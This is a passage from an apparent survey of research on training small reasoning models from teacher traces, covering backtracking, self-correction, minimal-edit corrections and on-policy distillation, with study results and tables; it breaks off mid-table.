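These percentages partly reflect how good the models are. If a model's first answer is right, later checks have nothing to correct, and five checks add five confirmations to the count. The definition also excludes corrections made before the first proposed answer. If a model fixes a mistake on line twelve of a forty-line derivation before reaching its first answer, the fix counts as part of the first try. The study's finding that late checks seldom matter therefore doesn't imply that backtracking in general is useless.

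Kang and colleagues also tested removing the late checks by training a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B as soon as it produced an answer. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, with the largest drop on AIME 2025, from 70.8% to 65.0%. So the late checks have some effect in this model, although the detector may have stopped some traces too early.

The next experiment tested what students learn from such checks. The researchers took correct traces that stated the right answer more than six times and cut them at different proposed answers, from the first to the sixth. Every dataset had 28 million tokens, so the one with the longest traces had about half as many questions as the one with the shortest. On average across a Llama and a Qwen student, training on traces cut at the sixth proposed answer gave accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on traces cut at the first. Better first answers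 accounted for 3.75 of those points, and the students' own reflections for 0.3. The students also wrote over 5,600 more tokens of reflection per response.

Students trained on traces with real corrections were no better at correcting themselves than students trained on traces that only confirmed a right answer. The researchers had one trace of each kind for about 6,000 problems, and varied the share of correcting traces from 0% to 100%. A student's chance of following a wrong answer with a right one stayed between 4% and 6%, with no trend.

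Confirmatory checks may still be useful training data. Kang and colleagues suggest that a model often checks an answer by solving the problem another way, so a trace with six proposals may show the student several ways to reach the same answer. On the pens question, a check might find that one pen costs £4/3 and multiply by 18. A student could learn this second method even if the check never changes an answer, and then use it on its first attempt at a new problem. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. A direct test could replace the checks with separate solutions to the same problems, at the same total length, and see whether the students do equally well.

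The pattern also appears with RL. In two before-and-after comparisons of models, better first answers accounted for gains of 7.7 and 4.6 points, while reflections accounted for 0.1 and 0.3 points.

### Counting expressions of doubt

Many studies count phrases such as "wait" and "I made a mistake" because that takes less work than measuring whether answers improve. Dixit, Liang and Telang (2026) relied on such a count in *Project Aletheia* to claim that they had transferred backtracking to a small model. The task was to make each variable in a set true or false so that every constraint held. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote traces that marked each conflict and undid the choice behind it, and 496 traces remained after a solver checked the final assignments. The researchers trained one seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on these traces and another on copies without the conflicts and reversals.

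The first model backtracked on 2 of 40 test problems and the second on none. This doesn't establish a difference, because if the two backtracking traces were distributed at random among all 80, both would belong to the first model about a quarter of the time. The paper doesn't give either model's accuracy.

Its sample trace doesn't contain a successful correction either. The student sets $x_3$ to false, as constraint 1 requires. It then reports that constraint 2 fails, backtracks and sets $x_3$ to true, which breaks constraint 1. No other variable has a value yet, so constraint 2 could fail only if it requires $x_3$ to be true. Either the puzzle has no solution or the student's check was wrong, but the count includes this as backtracking in both cases.

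A student can also become more accurate while backtracking less. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on physics problems, one with SFT on correct traces from a larger Qwen model and the other with RL on its own attempts. They counted only explicit reversals, such as "let me recalculate", as backtracking, and checked their patterns by hand on more than 400 traces.

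| | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 39.4 | 58.4 | 54.1 |
| Tokens per trace | 7,148 | 8,361 | 7,136 |
| Reversals per trace | 24.2 | 14.4 | 23.9 |
| Reversals per correct trace | 12.9 | 10.4 | 20.6 |
| Reversals per incorrect trace | 31.4 | 19.9 | 27.7 |

SFT made the traces longer and the reversals rarer, so a long trace isn't evidence of self-correction. The student evidently didn't need all of its original reversals to solve these problems. But on problems adapted from textbooks and research papers, SFT produced much smaller gains than RL. Woodward and colleagues suspect that SFT overrides the student's own habits of self-correction, but SFT and RL differ in too many ways to attribute the smaller gains to the lost reversals.

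They also conclude that RL moved backtracking towards problems the model can solve, but the figures support this less strongly than they appear to. After RL, the model solved harder problems, which involve more backtracking. If the newly solved attempts had contained as many reversals as the original model's average failure, the figure for correct traces would have risen from 12.9 to about 17.9 without any change in behaviour. That increase is roughly two-thirds of the observed rise. Comparing attempts at the same problem would be a better test.

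Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, also found that expressions of doubt became rarer after SFT. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict the product of a chemical reaction. The teacher, Kimi K3, could see the recorded product and was told to write concisely in a fixed format. Only 11% of its traces contained a phrase that suggested backtracking. The student used such phrases in every trace before training and in 13% afterwards. Like its teacher, it now usually went straight to an answer, and its accuracy rose from 1.2% to 31.0%. The accuracy of a 27-billion-parameter student trained on the same traces rose from 26.3% to 79.0%, so a lack of visible doubt didn't prevent a strong student from learning the task.

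A prompt to consider alternatives made the smaller student's expressions of doubt about 2.4 times as frequent but didn't improve its accuracy. Aneesh and colleagues warn that their count is a surface measure, which they haven't checked against human labels, and they use it only to compare conditions. Their caution is justified because the list of phrases they count includes "rather than" and "instead of", which a chemist could use to explain why one group of atoms reacts and another doesn't. The list also includes "hmm" and "actually", which Woodward and colleagues deliberately leave out, so the rates in the two studies aren't comparable.

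### Telling a student that it is wrong

Aneesh and colleagues also measured what happens to the smaller student's answers when every prediction, right or wrong, gets the same fixed reply. The table gives the results after two further stages of training on the student's own outputs. At that point, 41.6% of its first answers were right.

| What happens after the first answer | Right answers lost (%) | Wrong answers rescued (%) |
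|---|---|---|
| A neutral request to review it | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| A message that it is wrong | 32.3 | 6.4 |
| A message that it is right | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| A new attempt, with no message | 25.1 | 17.4 |

Telling the student that its answer is wrong lowers its score by about 9.7 points, according to the formula at the start of this section. A new attempt leaves the score almost unchanged, because it corrects nearly as many answers as it makes wrong. It also corrects far more wrong answers than the message does. If the student responded to the message by working through the reaction again, it should do at least as well as on a new attempt. Instead, it seems to treat the message as an instruction to give a different answer.

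The test is somewhat unfair to the student, because the chat format removes its earlier reasoning and leaves only the answer, so it can't look for the faulty step and has to start again. The extra training also made the student more vulnerable to the message. After the first stage, the message lowered its score by 3.7 points more than a neutral review did. After the last stage, the difference was 9.2 points, even though the student used fewer phrases expressing doubt in its replies by then.

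The student's unprompted revisions look better. The researchers extracted every molecule the student wrote down while reasoning, except the starting materials. After the last stage, only 8% of traces moved from one molecule to a different one. Of those moves, 26% went to the recorded product, 2% went away from it, and the rest were between two other molecules. Some of the molecules are intermediate stages of the reaction, so a move to the product may be the next step in the chemistry rather than a correction.

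## Should the editor rewrite the whole trace or change as little as possible?

Student models trained on corrections often still miss their own mistakes, probably in part because so much of the training text isn't theirs. A full rewrite by a teacher contains wording and steps that the student would almost never produce, so much of what the student learns from SFT is style. The rewrite also replaces the student's openings with the teacher's, so the student practises continuing from the teacher's text even though it has to continue from its own when it works alone.

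The pens question can illustrate this with some invented probabilities. Suppose the student has written "18" and would normally go on to "× 4 = 72". A small edit changes what follows the 18 and keeps the student's style:

| Small edit | 18 | ÷ | 3 | × | 4 | = | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probability | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Loss | 0.11 | 3.00 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

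A full rewrite might begin like this:

| Full rewrite | Observe | that | each | unit | of | sale | comprises | three | pens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probability | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Loss | 4.61 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 3.00 | 0.69 | 1.61 | 3.91 | 0.69 | 0.11 |

The small edit has a total loss of 3.5, and 85% of it is on the division sign, where the student goes wrong. The rewrite's loss reaches 17.0 before any calculation appears. Only 4% of that is on "three", the word that corrects the student's mistake, while half is on "Observe" and "comprises".

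The division sign is also unlikely, so probability alone can't distinguish a teacher's good ideas from its mannerisms. The small edit also deletes the mistake, so the student gets no example of how to recover from a mistake.

Few studies compare the two approaches directly. ReDiST's repairs beat explanations written from scratch, but the repairs weren't minimal edits. Most of the other evidence comes from methods that reduce the mismatch in other ways.

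### Moving expert text towards the student

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, treat SFT as off-policy learning, in which a model learns from text that some other writer produced. In theory, a developer can correct for this by giving each response $y$ to a question $x$ the weight

$$w(x,y)=\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{expert}}(y\mid x)}$$

In practice, these weights become extreme. If the student gives each token a probability 10% lower than the expert does, a 200-token response gets a weight of less than one in a billion. Zhao and colleagues therefore change the data before training:

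1. The student attempts each problem ten times. If any attempt is correct, one correct attempt replaces the expert's solution.
2. If all ten fail, the student reads the expert's solution and makes ten more attempts, with instructions to solve the problem in its own way.
3. If those fail too, the dataset keeps the expert's solution.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the student, 60% of about 48,000 samples were its own solutions, 24% were retellings and 16% were still the expert's. The student's own solutions had an average log-probability of −83, compared with −184 for the expert's solutions to the same problems. Retelling helped much less, raising the average from −281 to −259. These log-probabilities appear to be totals for whole responses, so they also depend on response length.

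The student averaged 21.7% on five maths tests before training, 23.2% after SFT on the expert's solutions and 30.3% after SFT on the rewritten data. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SFT on the expert's solutions lowered the average from 15.4% to 11.4%, while SFT on the rewritten data raised it to 19.1%.

Changing the loss worked even better than changing the text. Dynamic fine-tuning multiplies each token's loss by the student's current probability for that token, so very unlikely tokens have little influence. It brought the Qwen student to 36.6% on the expert's original solutions and 42.0% on the rewritten data. But it also reduces the influence of unlikely tokens that matter. In the pens example, it would make the push towards the division sign 20 times weaker.

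Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, identify a weakness in retelling. Retellings are answer-conditioned, so they may still be unlikely text for a student that sees only the question. They use RL to train a rewriter, which is a copy of the student with a small set of added parameters. Its reward is

$$r = r_{\text{task}}\,\big(1+\lambda_1 r_{\text{dist}}+\lambda_2 r_{\text{div}}\big)$$

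The first term is 1 if the final answer is right and a judge model accepts the reasoning, and 0 otherwise. The second is higher when the original student, given only the question, assigns the rewrite a higher probability. It is based on the average loss per token, which in the pens example is 0.5 for the small edit and 1.9 for the full rewrite. The third rewards variety among rewrites of the same solution.

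The table shows average scores on maths tests and on general tests that exclude maths. The last row is for applying RL directly to the student, without rewriting any data.

| Training | Llama 3B, maths | Llama 3B, general | Mistral 7B, maths | Mistral 7B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 45.2 | 10.6 | 40.5 |
| SFT on expert solutions | 21.8 | 37.3 | 15.4 | 32.8 |
| SFT on self-solved and retold solutions | 20.3 | 40.4 | 14.6 | 34.4 |
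| SFT on the trained rewriter's output | 21.1 | 43.2 | 16.5 | 37.6 |
| RL on the student | 19.8 | 43.2 | 13.6 | 36.3 |

The main benefit is that the student forgets less. With the Llama model, training on the expert's solutions gave slightly better maths scores but lowered scores on the general tests by eight points, compared with two for the rewriter's output. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward for likely text, the general score fell from 43.2 to 39.4, so familiar wording seems to protect existing skills. The comparison slightly favours the rewriter because it trained on 50,000 problems that the SFT baselines didn't use.

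### Scoring the student's words instead of replacing them

A teacher can also guide a student without writing anything. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an attempt and the teacher reads it, giving a probability for each token the student chose. The training signal at position $t$ is

$$k_t=\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log p_T(y_t\mid x_T,y_{<t})$$

where $p_T$ is the teacher and $x_T$ is whatever the teacher can see, which may include the solution. A positive $k_t$ makes the student's token less likely in future. In the pens example, the student wrote "×" after "18" with a probability of 0.90. If a teacher that knows the solution gives it 0.05, then $k_t$ is 2.9. The rest of the line, "4 = 72", would get scores near zero, because 72 does follow from 18 × 4.

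The score discourages "×" but doesn't indicate what should replace it, whereas an edited text would contain the division sign and the working that follows it. Some methods compare the two models' probabilities for every possible next token. This identifies alternatives, but only one token at a time, so the student isn't trained on the working that would follow an alternative.

Scoring always uses the student's current mistakes, whereas a fixed set of edited traces goes out of date. But scoring requires access to the teacher's probabilities and a compatible vocabulary. It also leaves no edited text to inspect, so a bad correction is harder to find.

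Ye, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Edit, Don't Imitate*, combine scoring with the idea of a small edit. Their students solve geometry problems from diagrams, and many failures begin with a misread diagram. The teacher sees a written description of the diagram, a reference solution and the student's failed attempt. Its prompt asks for the smallest edits that would correct every error, but the teacher never writes the corrected version. It only scores the student's original tokens, and training uses the set $M$ of tokens with a positive $k_t$:

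$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}+\frac{\lambda}{|M|}\sum_{t\in M}k_t$$

The first term is ordinary RL on the student's correct attempts. The second applies to about 2% of the tokens in failed attempts. In one 515-token response, the student mistook a side of a triangle for the hypotenuse. A teacher given only the description flagged 224 tokens, many of them in correct passages. With the minimal-edit prompt, the teacher flagged the phrase about the hypotenuse.

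Tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability have to be left out of training because the failed attempt is in the teacher's prompt. The teacher can predict most of the text by copying it, so a high probability is weak evidence that a token is good. When Ye and colleagues included those tokens, or chose a random 2% of tokens instead, training became unstable.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a student with two billion parameters. The training problems come from Geometry3K, and MathVerse is a separate test.

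| Training | Geometry3K | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 37.8 |
| SFT on correct sampled traces | 39.2 | 35.4 |
| RL on final answers | 44.7 | 42.1 |
| Scores on every token, from an 8B teacher that saw the description | 48.7 | 40.0 |
| Minimal-edit scores from an 8B teacher | 55.4 | 45.8 |
| Minimal-edit scores from a frozen copy of the student | 49.8 | 46.9 |

The last row suggests that a teacher doesn't have to be stronger if it can see the solution and only has to judge an existing attempt. The evidence for the minimal-edit prompt itself is weaker. The method also uses RL and a reference solution, which the every-token teacher didn't have, and no experiment combined the ordinary prompt with RL and the same selection of tokens. With an eight-billion-parameter student, every-token scoring reached 70.8% on Geometry3K, about the same as the minimal-edit method's 69.9%.

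The results also depend heavily on $\lambda$. The student scored 55.4% with $\lambda = 0.01$, but only 43.2% with 0.005 and 40.7% with 0.05, both below RL alone. Either the method is very sensitive to $\lambda$ or the best run was partly lucky.

### Finding the step to repair

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Revise Reasoning with Segment-wise On-Policy Distillation*, have the teacher write a replacement for only a sentence. In failed attempts, their method looks for sentences where the student was uncertain throughout, rather than looking for errors directly. It scores each sentence by the average entropy of its tokens minus the standard deviation. Subtracting the standard deviation helps avoid sentences with only a single uncertain word.

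The teacher reads the chosen sentence and the text before it, rewrites the sentence, and continues to a final answer. If the answer is correct, the method keeps only the first sentence of the rewrite. A preference loss similar to DPO then trains the student to favour the teacher's sentence over its own. The other tokens get ordinary teacher scores.

The Qwen3-4B student scored higher on AIME 2025 with the method than with scoring alone (63.0% against 61.1%), but lower on MATH-500 (89.1% against 90.7%). Across four students and eight maths and coding tests, the method's average relative gain over competing methods was about 5%.

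One ablation changes the training signal but keeps the source of the replacement text the same. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the preference loss with SFT on the teacher's sentences, the student's score on AIME 2024 fell from 64.5% to 43.0%. This suggests that a student benefits more from comparing an edit with its own sentence than from imitating the edit, but some of the ablation runs may have been unstable. All three ablations, including one that chose sentences at random, scored between 70% and 76% on MATH-500, far below the 90.7% from scoring alone.

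Shen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Repaired Reasoning*, search more deliberately for the mistake. A separate diagnostic model reads the student's failed attempt alongside a reference solution, finds the earliest substantive error and repairs that step. The student then continues from the repair without seeing the solution. If it fails again, the diagnostic model looks for another error in the new text. In a test on 100 failed attempts, one repair led to a correct answer 51% of the time, two repairs 85% and three 95%.

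The repair mainly tests the diagnosis. If the student reaches the right answer after the repair, training uses the original failed attempt, with a frozen copy of the student as the teacher that scores it. The teacher sees an explanation of the error when scoring the faulty step, and a short derivation of the repaired result when scoring the text before that step. The faulty step has a weight of 1, the earlier text has a weight of 0.1, and everything after the error is left out. If no repair leads to the right answer, the teacher sees the reference solution and scores the whole attempt.

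The three methods differ in what they take as a sign of trouble and how much of the text they train on:

| | Minimal-edit | Segment-wise | Root-cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of trouble | The teacher finds a token less likely than the student did | The student was uncertain throughout a sentence | A diagnostic model identifies the earliest error |
| Tokens trained on in a failed attempt | About 2% | One pair of sentences, plus scores on the rest | The faulty step, and lightly the text before it |
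| Replacement text | None | One sentence, which the student learns to prefer | One step, used mainly to test the diagnosis |

Root-cause repair averaged 44.2% on three competition tests with Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 40.3% when a teacher that had the full solution scored every token. The gain was 3.6 points with both the four- and eight-billion-parameter models. When the student's continuation wasn't used to test the diagnosis, the 1.7B model scored 40.6%, so an unverified diagnosis seems to add almost nothing.

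Root-cause repair may help more by leaving good text alone than by correcting bad text. Shen and colleagues measured how far training moved the student's predictions. Root-cause repair caused 45% less change on sound passages than scoring every token with the full solution, but it brought the student only 4% closer to the teacher's corrected predictions on faulty steps.

### When the student's text leads the teacher astray

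Keeping the student's words is useful only if the teacher can work from them. In *SCOPE*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this by having a 1.5-billion-parameter student attempt 2,000 maths problems four times each. They cut off the failed attempts at different points and asked a 7-billion-parameter teacher to finish them. They also divided the attempts into quarters by the teacher's perplexity. The table shows how often the teacher reached the right answer.

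| Share of the failed attempt kept | Most predictable quarter (%) | Least predictable quarter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64.9 | 45.4 |
| 40% | 55.8 | 40.2 |
| 60% | 44.8 | 34.5 |
| 80% | 35.8 | 28.6 |

The decline down each column is good evidence that flawed text misleads the teacher, because each column follows the same attempts. The difference between the columns is harder to interpret, because the least predictable attempts may come from harder problems and the experiment doesn't include the teacher's success rate when starting from scratch.

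This is a reason for an editor to cut a failed trace at its first serious error rather than continue from the end. Some failed traces contain little worth keeping. In one of the least predictable attempts, the student wrote thousands of repeated digits, and a fresh solution would be better there than any small edit.

Zheng and colleagues respond by weighting each failed attempt in inverse proportion to the teacher's perplexity. For correct attempts, they reinforce the student's own text without using the teacher, with more weight on solutions the student assigned low probability. Their method averaged 55.2% on six maths tests, compared with 52.3% for ordinary scoring. However, it used eight attempts per question instead of one, and each training step took nearly three times as long.

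The weighting is also gentler than they suggest. They describe the worst attempts as getting weights near zero, but the extreme quarters have average perplexities of 1.36 and 2.38, so a typical attempt in the best quarter gets only 1.75 times the weight of one in the worst. The direction of the weighting still seems to matter, since reversing the weights on failed attempts lowered the AIME 2024 score from 42.7% to 38.6%.

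### When the teacher relies on what only it can see

Showing the teacher a solution should keep it from getting lost, but the teacher may then copy results instead of working them out. Shen and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B worked solutions to AIME 2024 problems, and its accuracy rose from 71.7% to 99.2%. When they excluded correct responses that took a necessary result from the solution without deriving or checking it, 75.8% remained. One response to a 2025 problem contains a question about where the number 56 comes from, followed by a note that the reference solution uses it and the sentence "I can accept this."

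*Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (Du, Xie et al., 2026) measured what students learn from such a teacher. The teacher and student were copies of the same four-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the teacher also saw a full solution, a plan or a list of subproblems. With eight attempts per problem, the model solved 76.4% of the training problems unaided and between 95.9% and 99.4% with this help. Yet students trained on the teacher's scores got 56%, 56% and 63% on AIME 2025, down from 66% before training. Some of them referred to "the given solution" when there was none.

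Du and colleagues then looked at the tokens on which the teacher and student disagreed most. About 3% of tokens accounted for 52% of the total disagreement, so a few tokens dominate the training signal. Like the anchoring measures, this disagreement compares a model's predictions with and without private material, which in this test was a graph of the solution's steps. Where the disagreement was strong, the researchers let the teacher continue for a few tokens to see where its predictions were leading. Within 16 tokens, 64 continuations contained a recognisable sign of correction, such as "an error", and 507 mentioned the private graph.

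These counts probably exaggerate the imbalance, because a teacher can correct a step without saying so, whereas mentions of "the private reasoning DAG" (the graph's name) are easy to spot. The harm to students is also uncertain. A ten-point fall on AIME 2025 is only three problems, and in the study's main comparison, a student whose teacher saw full solutions scored the same as the untrained model. Shen and colleagues found gains from this kind of training, though they measured average accuracy rather than whether any of eight attempts succeeded.

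Showing the teacher less appears to help. Du and colleagues reveal only the steps the student has already established and the ones that come immediately next. On three competition tests, the share of problems solved within eight attempts was 68.9% with this restriction, up from 62.2% when the teacher saw the whole graph.

They also reduce the weight of a disagreement when the teacher's continuation would be either very predictable or very surprising to a student that sees only the question. If $L$ is the student's average loss on the continuation, the weight is

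$$w=\frac{L}{\beta}\,e^{\,1-L/\beta}$$

which peaks at 1 when $L=\beta$. In an audit of about 15,000 continuations, 91% of those with a loss of 4 or more relied on private material. When the teacher favours the student's token, $\beta$ is 1 and a loss of 4 gives a weight of 0.20. When the teacher objects to the token, $\beta$ is 2.5 and the weight is still 0.88, so the filter does little at a loss of 4 in the very cases where the teacher is trying to change what the student wrote.

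## How much backtracking should a trace contain?

The developer has to decide how many wrong turns and checks a trace should contain, whether the teacher rewrites all of it or a single sentence. The student never practises recovering from mistakes if there are too few, but too many make it waste tokens on needless doubts or teach it to abandon good work.

### Setting the number directly

*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of backtracks in traces for the puzzles Countdown, Sudoku and Arc 1D (working out the rule that turns one row of numbers into another). Programs wrote the traces, each with a fixed number of detours into wrong branches. Three student models trained on these traces by SFT and then on the puzzles by RL. The table gives the percentage of puzzles they solved in one attempt.

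| Puzzle | Backtracks per trace | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D | 0 | 90.1 | 94.1 | 91.5 |
| | 1 | 86.9 | 92.1 | 85.3 |
| | 2 | 86.1 | 89.3 | 87.2 |
| | 3 | 84.8 | 91.4 | 82.6 |
| Countdown | 0 | 38.9 | 38.6 | 37.6 |
| | 1 | 69.7 | 59.4 | 63.0 |
| | 2 | 60.8 | 57.7 | 48.2 |
| | 3 | 32.4 | 31.4 | 44.4 |
| Sudoku | 0 | 14.4 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| | 1 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 23.4 |
| | 5 | 28.9 | 32.1 | 25.2 |
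| | 10 | 0.0 | 28.0 | 26.9 |

The best number of backtracks was zero for Arc 1D, one for Countdown, and five or ten for Sudoku. Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems need more backtracking. That is plausible, but three puzzles are too few to establish it, and it is unclear whether Countdown is harder than Arc 1D. Before training, the smaller Qwen model solved 1.8% of Arc 1D problems and 0.4% of Countdown problems, so both were nearly impossible for it. The puzzles also differ in how much search they require, which may matter more than difficulty.

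The Sudoku results are also less orderly than the conclusion suggests. The smaller Qwen model's two scores of zero look like failed training runs, since the same model reached 14.4% with no backtracks. For Llama, most of the gain came from the first backtrack.

Some backtracking data seems necessary for Sudoku. When the smaller Qwen model went straight into RL, its reward stayed at 0.1, the bonus for a correctly formatted response, so it was getting essentially no answers right. It also couldn't produce its own correct traces for SFT. But having the right number of backtracks isn't enough. In an earlier version of the study, students trained on questions paired with responses to different questions scored 0% on all three puzzles, even after RL.

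### One long search or many short attempts

Instead of backtracking, a student model can start over with a new attempt. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin et al.) compared the two approaches on Countdown and Sudoku, using small models trained from scratch. The backtracking model learned from full records of depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying the next. The direct model learned only the correct path from each successful record. At test time, the direct model made many separate attempts and succeeded if any was right.

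The comparison held computation equal, not the number of tokens. A language model relates each new token to all the earlier ones, so long texts cost more per token. For $N$ texts of $T$ tokens, the cost is

$$N L\left(c\,T+d\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\right)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the width of the model and $c$ is a fixed cost per token in each layer. For the 17-million-parameter Countdown model, one search of 4,096 tokens costs about 45% more than 32 attempts of 128 tokens each.

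The direct model did better on Countdown and the searching model did better on Sudoku. Qin and colleagues attribute this mainly to depth. Their Countdown problems take three operations, while their Sudoku boards have 50 to 60 empty cells. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes three steps without a mistake in 73% of attempts, but 55 steps in only 0.3%. Backtracking keeps the correct steps, which a fresh attempt would discard along with the wrong one.

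They tested this by changing the depth. In a stacked version of Countdown, the player has to reach one target with four numbers and then a second target with four more. The direct model's lead shrank and, at some budgets, disappeared. In an easier Sudoku with ten more cells filled in, the searching model's lead shrank too, though the smaller model size showed no clear trend.

The demonstrated search was also less successful in Countdown than in Sudoku. The program solved only 57% of the Countdown problems, and the searching model imitated it closely, solving 102 of 200 test problems. Larger models did no better. The direct model could find its own way to a solution, and it solved most problems in fewer than ten attempts. In Sudoku, the program solved about 97% of the boards, so imitating it held the students back much less.

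Some of the written search was also unnecessary. Leaving one intermediate step out of each Countdown search raised the number of problems the searching model solved from 102 to 124, roughly matching the direct model. A shorter trace can apparently let a student do a step without writing it down.

The comparison favours repeated attempts because a program can instantly check a Countdown or Sudoku solution. Choosing the direct model's most common Countdown answer instead worked little better than a single attempt. Developers therefore have more reason to teach backtracking when their tasks lack a quick automatic checker.

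RL also changed the result. After RL on the same Countdown questions, the searching model solved nearly 70% of the test problems, more than the program it had learned from. The direct model solved just over 40% in one attempt, but its attempts had become so similar that further ones added little. Cai and colleagues found similar figures on Countdown, where their students reached 59–70% with one backtrack and 38–39% with none. Both studies favour some backtracking if RL follows and the student gets one attempt, although they seem to disagree about Countdown.

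### Continuing the line that the trace abandoned

Traces from reasoning models often have too much backtracking, and in the wrong places. Kang and colleagues found that models reflect more on easy problems than on hard ones. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Retro-Search*, look for changes of approach that a trace could have done without:

1. They take a trace with the right answer and split it wherever a word such as "but", "wait" or "alternatively" signals a new line of thought.
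2. At the end of the first line of thought, a revising model continues the text. It can't use those words in its next step, so it has to stay with the current approach. After that step it can write freely.
3. The model does this twice, and each continuation gets a value of $0.9^{n}R$. Here $n$ is the number of steps remaining, and $R$ is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise.
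4. If the better continuation has a higher value than the rest of the original trace, it replaces it. The procedure then moves to the next line of thought in the updated trace.

Suppose a trace for the pens question reads "18 ÷ 3 = 6 groups. Wait, maybe I should find the price of one pen", and then works through several steps with fractions of a pound before it reaches £24. The revising model would continue from "6 groups" and could write "6 × 4 = 24", which is correct and shorter, so it would replace the detour. Since the original trace is always correct, the formula keeps the correct version with fewer steps. Replacing 0.9 with any other number between 0 and 1 would give the same choices.

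The revising model works without the reference answer, so this kind of editing avoids the main cause of rationalisation. It could still favour a continuation that skips a needed check, but happens to be right, over a careful one.

In the main experiment, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) generated the original traces, and a distilled version with 32 billion parameters revised them, starting at a random point in each trace to save computation. The table gives the students' average accuracy on seven maths tests and average response length in tokens, over five runs.

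| Student | Accuracy, original traces | Accuracy, revised traces | Length, original traces | Length, revised traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 58.4 | 57.8 | 9,824 | 8,940 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 71.7 | 73.1 | 7,172 | 6,535 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 75.6 | 77.5 | 6,676 | 5,923 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 79.8 | 81.0 | 6,164 | 5,301 |

Responses became 9% to 14% shorter with little change in accuracy. The accuracy gains of one or two points are less certain than the reduction in length. When the student models always chose the most likely next token instead of sampling, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 1.6 points lower after training on the revised traces than after training on the originals.

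An editor apparently doesn't have to be stronger than the model that wrote the trace. It only has to finish a line of reasoning that the larger model began, and the filter removes its failed attempts. But this editor was trained on R1's traces, so a small model without that training might do worse.

A model can even revise its own traces, as R1-Distill-Qwen-7B did in a study by Lu and colleagues. After training on the revised traces, its accuracy rose from 64.5% to 69.5% (a relative gain of 7.7%) and its responses became 31% shorter when it always chose the most likely token. With sampling, accuracy slipped from 71.0% to 70.6% and responses became 21% shorter.

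The amount of backtracking in the student's responses also isn't proportional to the amount in its training data. Revision cut the words that signal backtracking in R1's traces by 71%, from 35.3 to 10.4 per trace. In the responses of the student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the number fell by only 12%, from 80.0 to 70.1.

### Tidying only the problems that the student has mastered

In *Incorporating Self-Rewriting into Large Language Model Reasoning Reinforcement*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) let the student edit its own reasoning during RL. The student first makes half of its usual attempts at a question. If any of them is wrong, it makes the other half as normal. If all are right, it rewrites its reasoning to be more organised, coherent and accurate, then answers again from the rewritten version. If those answers are also right, the rewritten attempts get a reward of 1 and the originals get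 0.

This uses questions from which the student would otherwise learn nothing under GRPO, and it leaves the student free to explore on questions it still gets wrong. The prompt has no instruction to shorten the text, but the typical rewrite was about half as long as the original.

| Student | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66.9 | 66.2 | −35% |
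| Qwen3-4B | 76.1 | 76.5 | −45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 78.8 | −46% |

These are averages over four tests of maths, science, logic and general knowledge. Ordinary RL shortened the 8B student's responses by only 8%. When Yao and colleagues had the student rewrite its reasoning for every question, including those it got wrong, its responses became 50% shorter but accuracy fell to 77.8%. A one-point difference is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that a student needs its longer reasoning mainly where it still makes mistakes.

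### Suppressing "wait" and repeated checks

Researchers have also suppressed backtracking as a trained model generates text. These experiments don't change the training data, but they help identify which passages a model needs. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!*, blocked 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "but" and "check". With QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained by RL, accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 66.7% to 68.0% and responses became 31% shorter. On AIME 2024, accuracy fell from 73.3% to 71.3% and responses became 16% shorter. With only 30 problems in each test, both changes in accuracy could be noise.

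When the words were blocked, the distilled Qwen3 models, which have 4 to 14 billion parameters, lost more than 12 points on AIME 2025, while the RL-trained Qwen3-32B lost about two. Wang and colleagues suggest that students trained by SFT depend on the form of the traces they learned from. The distilled models are also smaller, so size could explain some of the difference.

Blocking a word such as "but" or "alternatively" can prevent a useful change of approach as well as a redundant check. The method in *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) suppresses only rechecks. A small classifier detects when a model is about to recheck an earlier result, and the method then looks up the 30 most similar checks in a stored collection. If more than 80% of those 30 found no error, it inserts a sentence telling the model to move on. The table compares this method with suppressing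 every detected recheck, averaged over five maths tests.

| Model | Accuracy, no change | Accuracy, all suppressed | Accuracy, some suppressed | Length, all suppressed | Length, some suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
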